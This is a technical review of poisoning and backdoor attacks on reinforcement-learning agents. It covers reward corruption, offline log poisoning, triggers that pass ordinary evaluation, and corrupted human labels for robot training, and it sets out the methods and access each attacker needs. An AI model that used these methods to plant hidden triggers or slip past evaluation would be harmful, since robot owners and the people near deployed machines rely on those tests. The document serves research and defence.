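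A bonus for hitting the wall could be ten times smaller, about 0.14 per step, because the agent would collect it at every step it spends there. The attacker would then have to add the bonus at each of those steps. Attackers can therefore choose between a few large changes to the reward and many small ones.

An attacker who ignores long-run value can help the agent. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* describes an attacker who lures an agent towards the action with the lower immediate reward, but that action later leads to a much more rewarding state. In the paper's experiments, random corruption sometimes improved the agent's learning.

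Zhang and colleagues also calculated when an attack must fail. If the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ, the values that the agent learns by Q-learning eventually lie within Δ / (1 − γ) of the true ones. The agent therefore still learns the best policy if, in every state,

gap between best and second-best action > 2Δ / (1 − γ)

In the row of five states, the smallest gap is about 0.139, so no attack that changes rewards by less than 0.0069 can stop the agent from learning the correct policy. If changes above 0.132 are allowed, some attack is certain to succeed. The theory doesn't determine whether an attack can succeed between these thresholds, but attacks limited to 0.1 succeeded in the experiments. With γ at 0.99, the safe limit would be 1/200 of the gap, so the guarantee is weak for tasks with long horizons.

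To find a suitable false reward, Zhang and colleagues used a step from the 2019 paper *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*. The attacker first chooses the values Q′ that the agent should end up with, and then solves for the reward that produces them:

R′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − γ × expected value of the best action in the next state under Q′

The calculation requires the probability of every next state. An attacker who doesn't know Hopper's physics can't do it and has to use a cruder rule, with a penalty large enough to cover most cases.

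### Random corruption against two targeted rules

Xu and colleagues compared three crude rules in 2022, none of which needs any knowledge of the algorithm or the physics:

- **Random timing** adds or subtracts a fixed amount at randomly chosen steps, whatever the agent is doing.
- **Action evasion** subtracts a penalty when the agent's action is close to the one that a randomly generated policy would take, which makes some actions unattractive in every state.
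- **Action inducing** subtracts a penalty unless the agent's action is close to the random policy's, so the agent learns to copy that policy.

On average, random timing adds the same constant to every reward, so it should have little effect in tasks where every episode has the same length. The two targeted rules, evasion and inducing, suit different tasks. In a maze where only one turn leads to the exit, evasion may make the agent avoid that turn. In an open space, the agent can take another route if one direction is forbidden, and inducing does more damage because random walking rarely reaches the exit.

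The experiments covered eight tasks. In CartPole, LunarLander, MountainCar and Acrobot, which have a short list of possible actions, the agents used two variants of DQN, an algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimated value. In HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer, they used DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO, four common algorithms for continuous actions. The researchers capped the corruption at 0.5% to 20% of training steps and repeated each experiment ten times. They scored each run by the true reward of the best policy the agent reached, so a low score is strong evidence of damage.

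In Hopper, the attacker subtracted 25 points at a time from the reward of an agent that could earn about 4 points per step. Across the eight tasks, the penalty was three to seven times the range of average reward per step. A second cap limited the total change within an episode, which allowed 100 penalties in Hopper.

Altering rewards at random times did little damage in most cases. The targeted rules usually caused large losses, though they failed in a few cases, such as LunarLander with one of the DQN variants. Neither the evasion rule nor the inducing rule was consistently better, so an attacker who didn't know the task would have to guess which to use. Evasion did much more damage to DDPG in HalfCheetah, and inducing did more damage to a DQN variant in MountainCar.

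In Hopper, where the results include some smaller caps, the attack's effect depends sharply on the cap. Without an attack, the best policy's average return was 3,496 with SAC and 3,502 with TD3.

| Algorithm and rule | Cap 0.1% of steps | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, random timing | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
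| TD3, random timing | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

The evasion attack had almost no effect when capped at 0.1% of training steps (600), but ruined the agent's performance when capped at 2% (12,000). This is probably because an untrained agent constantly takes penalised actions, so the attacker can reach a small cap while the agent is still exploring. The true rewards then return, and the agent has the rest of its 600,000 steps to recover. The inducing attack did less damage at 2% than at 1% with both algorithms, which probably reflects variation between runs.

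These are also the only results here in which the return alone suggests how the robot moves. A Hopper that stands still earns about 1,000, so one whose best policy earns 23 almost certainly falls over within a few dozen steps. A robot that incurs a 25-point penalty on more than about one step in seven loses reward by staying upright, at least until the attacker uses up the episode's allowance. Falling may therefore be the easiest way to limit the loss, but the researchers didn't count falls.

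Random corruption sometimes hurt performance. In HalfCheetah, corrupting 1% of steps lowered DDPG's best return from 9,341 to 6,622 and TD3's from 9,610 to 7,694. HalfCheetah episodes all run to the same length, so the noise presumably slowed learning without changing which policy was best.

Reversing the sign of every reward would reverse the agent's goal if there were no cap, but with a 1% cap it did no better than random timing overall. It changes every reward, including those for actions the attacker wants, so it reaches the cap in the first 1% of training.

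The researchers also compared evasion with the attack from *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, under the limits used in that paper. On Swimmer with PPO, the average reward during training was 30.1 without an attack, 25.5 under the older attack and 14.8 under evasion. Evasion took about two minutes to compute, while the older attack took almost two hours. When the attacker built the rule around an expert policy, penalising the actions that work best, the average fell to −2.2. This version requires an expert policy before training starts, which an outsider wouldn't have.

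### Steering an agent to a chosen policy

The attacks so far aim only for poor performance. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead try to make the agent copy a policy that the attacker has chosen. Their false reward is

R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) − Δ × d(a, target action in s)

where d is the distance between the agent's action and the target's, on a scale from 0 to 1. In tasks with a short list of actions, d is 0 for the target action and 1 for every other. In MuJoCo, the penalty shrinks steadily as the agent's motor torques approach the target's, so the agent can tell which way to adjust them.

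The researchers used three kinds of target: a randomly generated policy, a medium policy that an agent reached partway through training, and an expert policy. They measured success by the average distance between the agent's actions and the target's during training. The table's last column gives the average amount by which the attacker changed each reward.

| Task and algorithm | Target | Distance without attack | Distance with attack | Average change per step |
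|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, DQN variant | Random | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Acrobot, DQN variant | Expert | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Hopper, DDPG | Random | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Hopper, DDPG | Medium | 0.54 | 0.17 | 3.4 |
| Hopper, DDPG | Expert | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| Walker2d, SAC | Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Walker2d, SAC | Medium | 0.50 | 0.33 | 9.9 |
| Walker2d, SAC | Expert | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 |

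The agents moved much closer to the target in every case, and came closest when the target was a random policy. The medium and expert Walker2d targets were the hardest to copy.

Xu and Singh describe the budgets as limited. That fits Acrobot, where the attacker changed about 2% of rewards to teach the random policy, but it fits MuJoCo less well. An expert Walker2d policy earns 4,622 points, or about 4.6 per step, while the attacker changed each reward by 9.0 on average. The attacker also has to alter nearly every reward, because any deviation from the target brings some penalty.

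The behaviour an attack induces can continue after the attack stops. In a second set of experiments, on HalfCheetah and MountainCar, the attacker had to stop when the total change to the reward reached a limit. With the highest limits, the agents stayed close to the target behaviour for a long time afterwards and drifted away slowly. By then they rarely tried anything else, so they had few chances to discover that other behaviour gave high rewards.

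Xu and Singh give unsafe behaviour as a reason to worry about such attacks, but they did not define any of their targets as unsafe. They measured only how closely the agents copied the targets, not falls or other violations. Their expert Hopper policy earns 3,562 points, nearly the standard threshold for a good hopper. The random targets would probably make a Hopper fall, since arbitrary torques rarely keep it balanced. An attacker with a dangerous policy could still use the same rule, because the method does not depend on whether the target is safe.

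### Attackers who watch the learner

Zhang and colleagues compared attacks that change the reward by a fixed rule, regardless of what the agent has learned, with adaptive attacks, which change it according to the agent's current value estimates.

In the row of five states, a fixed rule that could change rewards by up to 0.2 left the agent without the target policy for about 9,430 of 100,000 steps on average. With an adaptive attack that could change rewards by up to 1, the figure was about 30 steps. The fixed rule is slow because the attacker must wait for the agent to reach the left-hand end by chance. The adaptive attacker uses false rewards to draw the agent there, then to teach it the target action. In longer rows, the fixed rule's delay grew exponentially with the number of states, while the adaptive attack's grew only in proportion to that number.

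The adaptive attacker sees the agent's entire value table and knows the environment, far more than Xu and colleagues' attackers know. Its advantage also disappeared when it could change rewards by at most 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues ran one test on a deep agent, a DQN that had already learned to balance the pole in CartPole. To keep the problem manageable, they let only the last layer of its network change. The attacker was a reinforcement-learning agent rewarded for making the DQN perform badly. It ruined the DQN much faster than an attacker that subtracted 1.1 from every reward. Even that simpler attack was well chosen, because it turns the usual +1 per step into −0.1, which makes dropping the pole early the best strategy.

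*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism* describes an attack that also adapts to the learner, but corrupts only the updates where it estimates the effect would be largest. The attacker imitates the agent and estimates how much a limited change at each update would alter the agent's policy. In tests with four algorithms on tasks including Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, this timing did more damage than random timing in almost every case. The attack also worked when the attacker didn't know the agent's network, though less well.

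More recent work on such attacks is mostly outside robotics. *When Critics Disagree* (2026) attacks a SAC agent that controls a simulated wireless system. SAC trains two critics at once, and disagreement between them suggests that the agent's value estimates are uncertain. When they disagree, the attacker subtracts a small amount from the reward, but only with some probability, to avoid leaving a regular pattern. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), also set in a simulated wireless network, the attacker reverses or shrinks the reward whenever the agent is doing well. This attacker knows both the environment and the learning algorithm.

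*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports a failure that the adversarial MDP wouldn't predict. The agent is a transformer that works out a new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. In one grid task, the attacker raised the reward at the goal from 2 to 3. This should have made the goal more attractive, but the agent stayed in a low-reward square. It had never seen a reward of 3 during its original training. After further training on such attacks, it ignored the change.

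### Poisoning a fixed log

When the agent learns offline, the attacker can study the whole log and take time editing it. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a plausible attacker as someone who supplies or processes part of a shared dataset that developers later use to save money.

But the attacker loses an advantage they have online. An online agent that avoids an action never learns what it was worth, while an offline agent's data includes examples of good behaviour regardless of the attack. Offline algorithms are also usually pessimistic, meaning they avoid behaviour the log doesn't cover. The attacker therefore has to make bad recorded behaviour look better than good recorded behaviour.

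In their 2024 work, Xu and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. They reverse the sign of every reward in a copy of the log and train an agent on it. This agent learns roughly the worst policy the log supports.
2. They train a series of five good policies, lowering the rewards near each one before looking for the next, so that the set covers different ways of doing well.
3. In the real log, they raise the reward of actions close to the bad policy's and set the reward of actions close to any good policy's to a low value.

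The attacker never knows the victim's algorithm, and the researchers always built the attack with a different one. The attack changed the rewards by the same total amount as reversing 30% of them at random. The scores below come from D4RL, a standard set of offline data, where 0 is roughly the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. Each score is an average of five runs.

| Data, victim's algorithm | Clean | Policy contrast | Random 30% reversed | Promote a random policy | Penalise a random policy | Every reward reversed |
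|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 76.2 | 89.8 | 89.0 | 81.3 | 13.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 82.1 | 99.8 | 88.2 | 97.4 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 37.8 | 43.5 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 1.1 |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.8 | 73.1 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 80.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | 31.9 | 78.7 | 60.2 | 37.5 | −0.2 |
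| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 86.1 | 19.2 | 0.7 |

The policy contrast attack did the most damage in four of the six cases, and a simpler attack did more in the other two. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, promoting a random policy cut the score almost to zero, while the policy contrast attack barely lowered it. Across all six cases, the policy contrast attack lowered the total score from 488 to 331.

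The recorded data limit how much damage altered rewards can do to an offline agent. The Walker2d medium data come from a single policy of middling skill, and an agent trained on them still scored 67.7 when every reward had the wrong sign, because pessimism kept it close to the recorded behaviour, which was reasonably good. The medium-replay data contain everything an agent did while it was learning, including its early failures, and agents trained on them with reversed rewards scored near zero. It is therefore hard to teach an offline agent a dangerous behaviour that is missing from the data, and easier if the data contain many examples of it.

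The attack damaged all four algorithms that the researchers trained on the same poisoned Hopper data, but AWAC did much better than the others. The attacker also needs the entire log, which someone who supplied only part of it wouldn't have.

*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead allocates the budget to the recorded steps where the critic's estimate is furthest from its target. It derives a formula for dividing the budget on the basis that the model is most sensitive at those steps. This is similar to the label-flipping attacks, in which the attacker also looks for the few most influential data points.

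### An attack that shows only after the agent goes online

Developers often train an agent on logged data, then let it improve by acting in the real environment. Yu, Kang and Zhang's *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning* presents an attack that leaves the first stage looking normal and harms the agent in the second. Unlike a backdoor, the attack doesn't need a trigger in the agent's input, because the switch to the second stage activates it.

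The attack works by inflating the critic's estimates for actions that the log doesn't contain. Suppose the log mostly contains action A, worth 5, and never contains action B, worth 1. A pessimistic algorithm estimates A at 5 and B at 0. If poisoned rewards raise both estimates by 6, to 11 and 6, the agent still chooses A and passes every test. Once it trains online with true rewards, its estimate for A soon falls back to 5. Its estimate for B stays at 6 because it hasn't tried B, so it switches to B, the worse action.

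The attacker trains a stand-in agent on the log, calculates how small changes to the rewards would affect that agent's estimates for random actions, and adjusts the rewards to raise those estimates. In the MuJoCo experiments, Yu and colleagues changed 2% of the recorded rewards by up to 5 points each, averaging 4. The individual changes were large compared with the rewards in Hopper, which range from about 0 to 6.

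Returns stayed close to those of a clean agent throughout offline training. During online training, the return fell from about 3,000 to 2,600 in Hopper and from about 3,800 to 2,500 in Walker2d, where clean agents' returns varied between 3,200 and 4,000. It also fell in HalfCheetah. Adding the same bonus to every chosen reward had almost no effect in Hopper and HalfCheetah. An attacker with access to the victim's network could lower the Hopper return to about 2,000.

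The agents later recovered, since the online rewards were clean. Yu and colleagues therefore aimed for a deep, long dip in performance at the start of online training, when a physical robot would be acting in the world on its new estimates. Hopper's return fell by 13%, a modest loss, and they don't report what the robots did during the dip.

### How far this carries over to a learned reward

Once a corrupted reward model stops changing, the agent also trains in an adversarial MDP, but its rewards depend on the owner's clips and the remaining honest labels as well as on the attacker.

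One difference is that the evasion rule penalises particular actions in every state, whereas an annotator compares clips one or two seconds long and can't indicate which action was at fault. Some reward models can't represent such a rule at all. The one in the 2018 Atari study took only the screen as input, so a false label could lower the reward for the screens an action led to but not for the action itself.

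Preference labels also give the network little reason to learn a penalty as large as 25 points in a task where the reward is 4 points per step. A label records which clip won but not by how much, and once the model gives a high probability that one clip is better, further labels in its favour barely widen the gap between the clips' predicted rewards. Smaller penalties would still work if they outweighed the long-run advantage of the behaviour the attacker wants to suppress, but the calculation for the row of five states shows that this advantage can be ten times larger than the difference in value at any one step.

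In other ways, corrupting labels suits the attacker better than editing rewards directly. Each direct edit uses up some of the attacker's budget, and in Hopper the attack failed when the cap was too low. A flipped label counts against the budget only once, and the reward model then applies the false score to every later step. The false rewards continue after the budget runs out, unless the owner collects new labels or finds the false ones.

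False penalties may also be harder to correct than false bonuses. If a robot learns to kneel, annotators see it kneeling and can mark it down. If the reward model underrates steady hopping, the agent stops hopping, so annotators see few clips that could correct the mistake. Demotion was the easier attack on reward models in MuJoCo, so it may be the more serious threat to a training run. This is an inference from how the training loop works, and exploration or a varied set of early clips would weaken the effect.

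The adversarial MDP fits less well when labelling continues throughout training, because the reward model then changes as the agent learns and the predictions that depend on a fixed reward no longer strictly apply. An attacker among the annotators could adapt to each new batch of clips, but couldn't adjust the reward at each step as Zhang and colleagues' attacker does.

Xu and colleagues, like Xu and Singh, cite reliance on human feedback as a reason to study reward poisoning. A direct comparison with flipped labels would take few resources. Researchers could flip labels so that a reward model undervalues the actions the evasion rule penalises, measure how much of the penalty the model reproduces on the same Hopper states, and then train one agent on each reward.

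## Can the bad behaviour be made to appear only on a signal?

Researchers have trained agents that play Atari games or control simulated robots well until a chosen signal appears, and then do what the attacker wants. They call the hidden response a backdoor and the signal its trigger. The advantage for the attacker is that an agent with a backdoor still passes its tests, whereas nobody would deploy a Hopper whose return an attack had cut from 3,500 to 55.

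### Why ordinary evaluation misses it

A backdoored network in effect contains two policies. It acts like a well-trained agent in an ordinary state s, but takes the attacker's target action in δ(s), the same state with the trigger added. The attacker adds triggered states to the task and corrupts only what the agent learns in those states, so the resulting adversarial MDP rewards good behaviour in all other states.

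Operators usually evaluate an agent by averaging its return over a number of episodes. If the trigger appeared by chance in one in 10,000 episodes, a 100-episode test would miss it 99% of the time. Attackers can also choose triggers that never appear by chance. A trigger can be a sequence of events instead of a single image, and *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) deals with agents that fail only after an opponent makes a particular series of moves.

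Researchers can measure a backdoor because they planted it and know the trigger. They report how well the agent performs without the trigger, and either how often the trigger produces the target action or how far the return falls. They also need to test the trigger on an agent with no backdoor, because the signal itself can lower performance. In *When the World Lies* (2026), which plants backdoors in learned models of the environment, the trigger cut the success rate on a version of Reacher from 81% to 52% even when the model had no backdoor.

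### The first backdoors on Atari

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, planted the first backdoors in deep reinforcement-learning agents. They used six Atari games, including Breakout, Pong and Qbert, and a small patch in the corner of the screen as the trigger. They added the patch to as few as 20,000 of 80 million training frames (0.025%) and replaced the reward on those frames with +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 if it didn't.

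In Breakout, the measure was how many frames in a row had to show the patch before the agent lost a life. A clean agent lasted 723 frames on average, and the backdoored agents lasted 20 to 26. Without the patch, the backdoored agents lasted 621 to 741 frames and the clean one 613, so they played about equally well. With the patch, the backdoored agent lost a life almost as quickly when the attacker could change only the screens and rewards (26 frames) as when the attacker could also override the agent's actions during training (24).

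The researchers did not test robot control. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) later reduced the share of corrupted training steps to 0.003%. It targeted the moments when the target action would do the most damage, and choosing them requires detailed knowledge of the victim's task.

### Why a fixed reward often misses one of two aims

A backdoor has to cause the bad behaviour reliably when the signal appears and leave normal performance intact. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea argued in *SleeperNets* (2024) that a fixed reward bonus and penalty often achieve only one of these aims.

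A trigger doesn't work reliably when the target action has bad consequences later. Suppose the target action makes a Hopper fall immediately, and the attacker gives a reward of +1 for it and −1 for anything else. A robot that falls collects 1 in total. A robot that ignores the trigger loses 1 but goes on hopping for 3.8 per step, a discounted total of about 376 with γ at 0.99. To make falling the better choice, the attacker would have to raise the bonus and penalty to about 188 each, nearly 50 times the robot's normal reward per step. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea also construct a task in which no bonus is large enough, because ignoring the trigger lets the agent collect more of the attacker's bonuses later.

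Normal performance suffers when the bonuses are worth seeking out. In another example, an agent can reach the finish by a fast or a slow route. The slow route has more steps, so it offers more chances to meet the trigger and collect the bonus. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the slow route becomes better once the trigger appears on more than 1% of training steps.

Their own attack adjusts the false reward to the situation. In a triggered state, it rewards the target action and subtracts the estimated value of everything that follows, so later consequences no longer count. It also corrects the reward on the step before, so that reaching a triggered state is worth the same as reaching the ordinary one. The attacker makes these changes after each episode ends, in order to see what followed.

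In each cell below, the first figure is how often the trigger produced the target action, and the second is the agent's normal return as a share of a clean agent's. Both figures are averages over three training runs.

| Task | SleeperNets | Fixed reward, as in TrojDRL | Fixed reward, as in BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merging | 100% / 99% | 57% / 91% | 0.2% / 100% |
| Safety Car | 100% / 97% | 87% / 81% | 71% / 84% |
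| Car Racing | 100% / 97% | 73% / 27% | 44% / 98% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 39% / 100% |
| Breakout | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 98% | 99% / 84% |
| Qbert | 100% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 47% / 100% |

The comparison uses weakened versions of the older attacks, without overridden actions or optimised triggers, so that all three attacks had similar access. Even so, the TrojDRL version did nearly as well as SleeperNets on both Atari games, so the evidence against fixed rewards comes mainly from the driving tasks.

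Safety Car comes from Safety-Gymnasium, which records a safety cost, but the researchers report only the return and the trigger's success rate. The target action was to accelerate, and the trigger was a set of lidar readings that showed objects on all four sides of the car, which can't happen in that task. A success rate of 100% therefore means that the car accelerated when the trigger appeared, whether or not it hit anything.

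Another weakness of SleeperNets, which its designers acknowledge, is that its false rewards can grow so large that an operator looking for outliers may notice them. In the Hopper example, ignoring the trigger would bring a reward of about −376. The attack in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps every false reward within the range that the agent has already seen. It still succeeded every time in the Atari games Frogger and Pacman, with 0.3% of steps poisoned.

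### Poisoned rewards in Hopper and Walker2d

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) extended reward-only backdoors to MuJoCo. Their attacker edits only the rewards in the agent's stored experience. It looks for the smallest changes that make the target policy's action worth more than any alternative by a chosen margin, ε.

The target policy copies a normally trained agent except in triggered states, where it applies a fixed set of full-strength torques meant to make the robot fall. The trigger is a body position a trained robot seldom reaches: a head angle of 3 to 4 degrees in Hopper, and a backward lean of more than 34 degrees in Walker2d. During testing, the researchers activated the trigger by changing the angle the agent observed. They repeated each experiment five times.

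| Task | Agent | Return without trigger | Return with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Clean | 3,486 | 3,449 |
| Hopper | Poisoned, ε = 0.25 | 3,251 | 517 |
| Hopper | Poisoned, ε = 0.5 | 3,410 | 610 |
| Hopper | Poisoned, ε = 4 | 2,811 | 741 |
| Walker2d | Clean | 3,541 | 3,350 |
| Walker2d | Poisoned, ε = 0.25 | 3,378 | 962 |
| Walker2d | Poisoned, ε = 0.5 | 2,635 | 507 |
| Walker2d | Poisoned, ε = 4 | 2,694 | 363 |

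The paper's headline figures use different values of ε for Hopper and Walker2d. In Hopper, with ε at 0.5, the return fell by 2.18% without the trigger and by 82.31% with it. In Walker2d, with ε at 0.25, it fell by 4.59% without the trigger and by 71.27% with it. Some other settings caused larger falls with the trigger but also reduced normal performance more. The setting that worked best in Hopper reduced Walker2d's normal return by a quarter, so an attacker who couldn't run trials beforehand might choose a setting that reveals the backdoor.

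These results measure drops in return, not the number of dangerous acts. A return of 610 in Hopper suggests that the robot fell, since standing still earns about 1,000. Walker2d's 962 is harder to interpret. The return also includes whatever the robot earned before the trigger appeared, so it depends partly on when the researchers activated the trigger. They didn't report how often or how hard the robots fell.

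Small edits to rewards are harder to spot. In CartPole, three simpler ways of poisoning rewards also planted a working backdoor, but they changed the rewards in triggered states two to six times as much as the new method did. The new method instead spreads small changes over many ordinary states.

### A backdoor that raises the safety cost

*PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured unsafe behaviour directly. It used three Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a car, a simple point-shaped robot or a four-legged "ant" must reach a goal while avoiding eight hazard zones. The designers set a safety cost limit of 25 per episode. The trigger was a particular arrangement of five vases, which an attacker could set up without touching the robot.

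The attacker trains the whole policy, rather than poisoning rewards, and hands it to a user who outsourced the training or downloaded a finished model. Guo and colleagues first trained one agent that ignored the safety cost and another that respected it. They then trained a third to imitate the first when the vases were in the trigger arrangement and the second otherwise.

A backdoor counted as effective if the trigger raised the average cost and pushed it over the limit of 25. It counted as stealthy if the cost stayed within the limit without the trigger and the return was no lower with the trigger than without it. Of 45 combinations of task, safety algorithm and trigger frequency, 40 met both tests. Four of the five failures occurred when only one training episode in 25 contained the trigger.

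The results below are for RCPO, one of the three safety algorithms, with the trigger in one in 10 training episodes. Each cell gives the average over 100 episodes, first without the trigger and then with it.

| Task | Return, backdoored agent | Safety cost, backdoored agent | Safety cost, clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 18.0 / 24.7 | 16.3 / 41.9 | 20.1 / 20.1 |
| Point | 15.9 / 21.7 | 22.6 / 45.9 | 26.2 / 26.3 |
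| Ant | 25.1 / 34.3 | 19.7 / 27.8 | 20.4 / 22.0 |

The clean agent's cost hardly changed when the vases moved, so the backdoor caused most of the increase in cost. The backdoored agent's return rose with the trigger, presumably because the direct route to the goal runs through the hazards.

The effect varied widely between episodes. The car's triggered cost was 41.9, with a spread of about 40, so many triggered episodes probably stayed within the limit. The test for effectiveness is also lenient in borderline cases, since it counted an average cost of 25.25 as a success. These are still the strongest results on unsafe behaviour among the backdoor studies, because they measure the violations directly.

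### Backdoors that leave the reward alone

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that protecting the reward is not enough to prevent backdoors. A simulator computes the next state, but the owner's own code often computes the reward. The attacker in their study develops the simulator and can neither see nor change the reward.

The attack, called Daze, occasionally adds the trigger to the state that the simulator returns. If the agent responds with the target action, training continues normally. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones. Random actions usually earn less reward under the owner's correct reward function, so the agent learns to take the target action to avoid the loss.

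With the trigger on 1% of training steps, agents came close to the target torques in 92.4% of triggered states in HalfCheetah, 94.1% in Hopper and 98.5% in Reacher. Normal returns stayed near those of clean agents, and Hopper's was higher (2,322 against 2,085). On four Atari games, the trigger worked at least 97.6% of the time after appearing on 0.3% of training steps. In the MuJoCo tests, the trigger was an extra number in the agent's input, which a physical robot wouldn't have.

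The researchers also trained agents on camera images in simulation, then ran them on real robots. When the trigger was in view, a wheeled robot accelerated into another robot at a crossing, and a robot carrying a ball to a table turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. The researchers presented these as demonstrations and gave no count of how often the trigger worked on the real robots.

Daze did far better in MuJoCo than versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets that could alter rewards, which succeeded only 25.6% and 7.5% of the time in Hopper. But Rathbun, Lin and colleagues had adapted both attacks from tasks with a short list of actions, and they suggest that reward poisoning may need to be adapted differently for continuous control. Zhang, Lu and colleagues got large effects in Hopper by changing only rewards, so the comparison doesn't show that attacks on rewards are less effective.

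Another attack uses only genuine rewards. Developers often train game-playing agents against opponents that someone else supplies. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) built an opponent that occasionally signals the agent by doing nothing for four steps. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen moves, the opponent starts losing on purpose, so the agent earns real points for its response. In the Atari game Boxing, the signal worked 91.3% of the time against an agent with a memory. That agent's return fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when its opponent spent 30% of its steps on the signal. In Pong, the signal worked only 31% to 48% of the time.

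### What an outsider would need

The studies assume very different kinds of access, both while the agent trains and when the attacker sets off the backdoor:

| Attack | Access during training | Access at deployment | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TrojDRL* | Screens and rewards | The agent's screen | A training provider, or the supplier of a doctored environment |
| SleeperNets | Observations and rewards in finished episodes | The agent's observations | An intruder on the training server |
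| Zhang, Lu and colleagues | Stored rewards, and a well-trained policy to copy | One sensor reading | An intruder who can also reach the robot's sensors |
| *PNAct* | The whole training process | The position of five objects | Whoever trains or publishes the policy |
| Daze | The simulator's code | Something the robot will see | The simulator's developer, or a cloud provider |
| Liu and colleagues | One opponent's moves | An opponent's moves | Anyone whose opponent a developer adopts |

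Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker who can rewrite rewards and observations already has so much control that an attack is unnecessary. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea defend the assumption that attackers could have this access by pointing to 5,175 data breaches in a 2024 industry report, but that figure covers breaches of all kinds, not just intrusions into training systems. A backdoor could still be worth planting with such access, because it would remain after the owner removed the intruder, and a crudely sabotaged policy would fail its first test.

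An outsider's easiest option is to publish a useful simulator, opponent, trained policy or dataset. This requires no break-in, but a developer has to choose to use it. *CS-GBA* (2026) targets offline agents through poisoned Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d data.

The attacker also has to deliver the trigger, which is harder outside a simulator. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, placed printed patches on the floor in front of a small wheeled robot with a camera and lidar. The patches changed the camera image but not the lidar readings. The TrojDRL trigger worked in 34.5% of trials and the SleeperNets trigger in 21.3%, far below their rates in simulation. A method designed for this problem, which trained on many versions of the patch, reached 83.5%.

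None of these attacks works through preference labels. A dishonest annotator can't add a patch to the clips, but could use a rare body position as the trigger, as Zhang, Lu and colleagues did, and vote for the worse clip whenever that position appears. The owner's dataset would have to contain enough clips showing that position, but a position rare enough to stay hidden during evaluation would also be rare in the clips.

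## What does this mean for robots, vehicles and drones?

Developers already use models that have learned to judge behaviour to train machines that work in the real world. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, uses them to teach robot arms to make coffee and assemble boxes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses them to train its driving software. Researchers usually attack systems in which strangers compare clips and a reward model is trained on their votes, but neither company describes such a system in its published accounts. For these machines, corrupted feedback is more likely to come from operators, employees or the suppliers of pretrained models.

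### Robot arms that learn from success labels

Physical Intelligence trains a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a training cycle with three steps:

1. The robot attempts a task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. On some attempts, an operator watches and takes control when the robot goes wrong.
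2. A value function, which plays the part of a critic, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain before the robot succeeds.
3. The software tags each recorded action as positive if it improved the predicted outcome by more than a set threshold, and as negative otherwise. The model learns to reproduce all the actions together with their tags. When the robot works, the software asks for positive actions.

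The reward is −1 for every step before the end, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. One false success or failure label therefore changes the value function's training target at every step of the attempt. At 50 motor commands a second, a 100-second attempt has 5,000 steps.

Correctly labelled attempts dilute the error from a false label. Suppose the value function runs from −1 to 0, and a certain situation is worth −0.2 if the robot goes on to succeed and −1 if it fails. If the robot always succeeds from there but a dishonest labeller marks one attempt in ten as a failure, the average target falls only from −0.2 to −0.28.

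But the datasets are small enough for one person's labels to matter. In one test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier model often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. Someone who had marked the badly folded shirts as successes could presumably have reinforced the earlier mistake instead.

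A malicious operator could simply demonstrate a harmful movement instead of falsifying a reward, because the software tags every correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that human experts always correct the robot well. For box assembly, operators could step in during 360 of the 960 attempts in each round.

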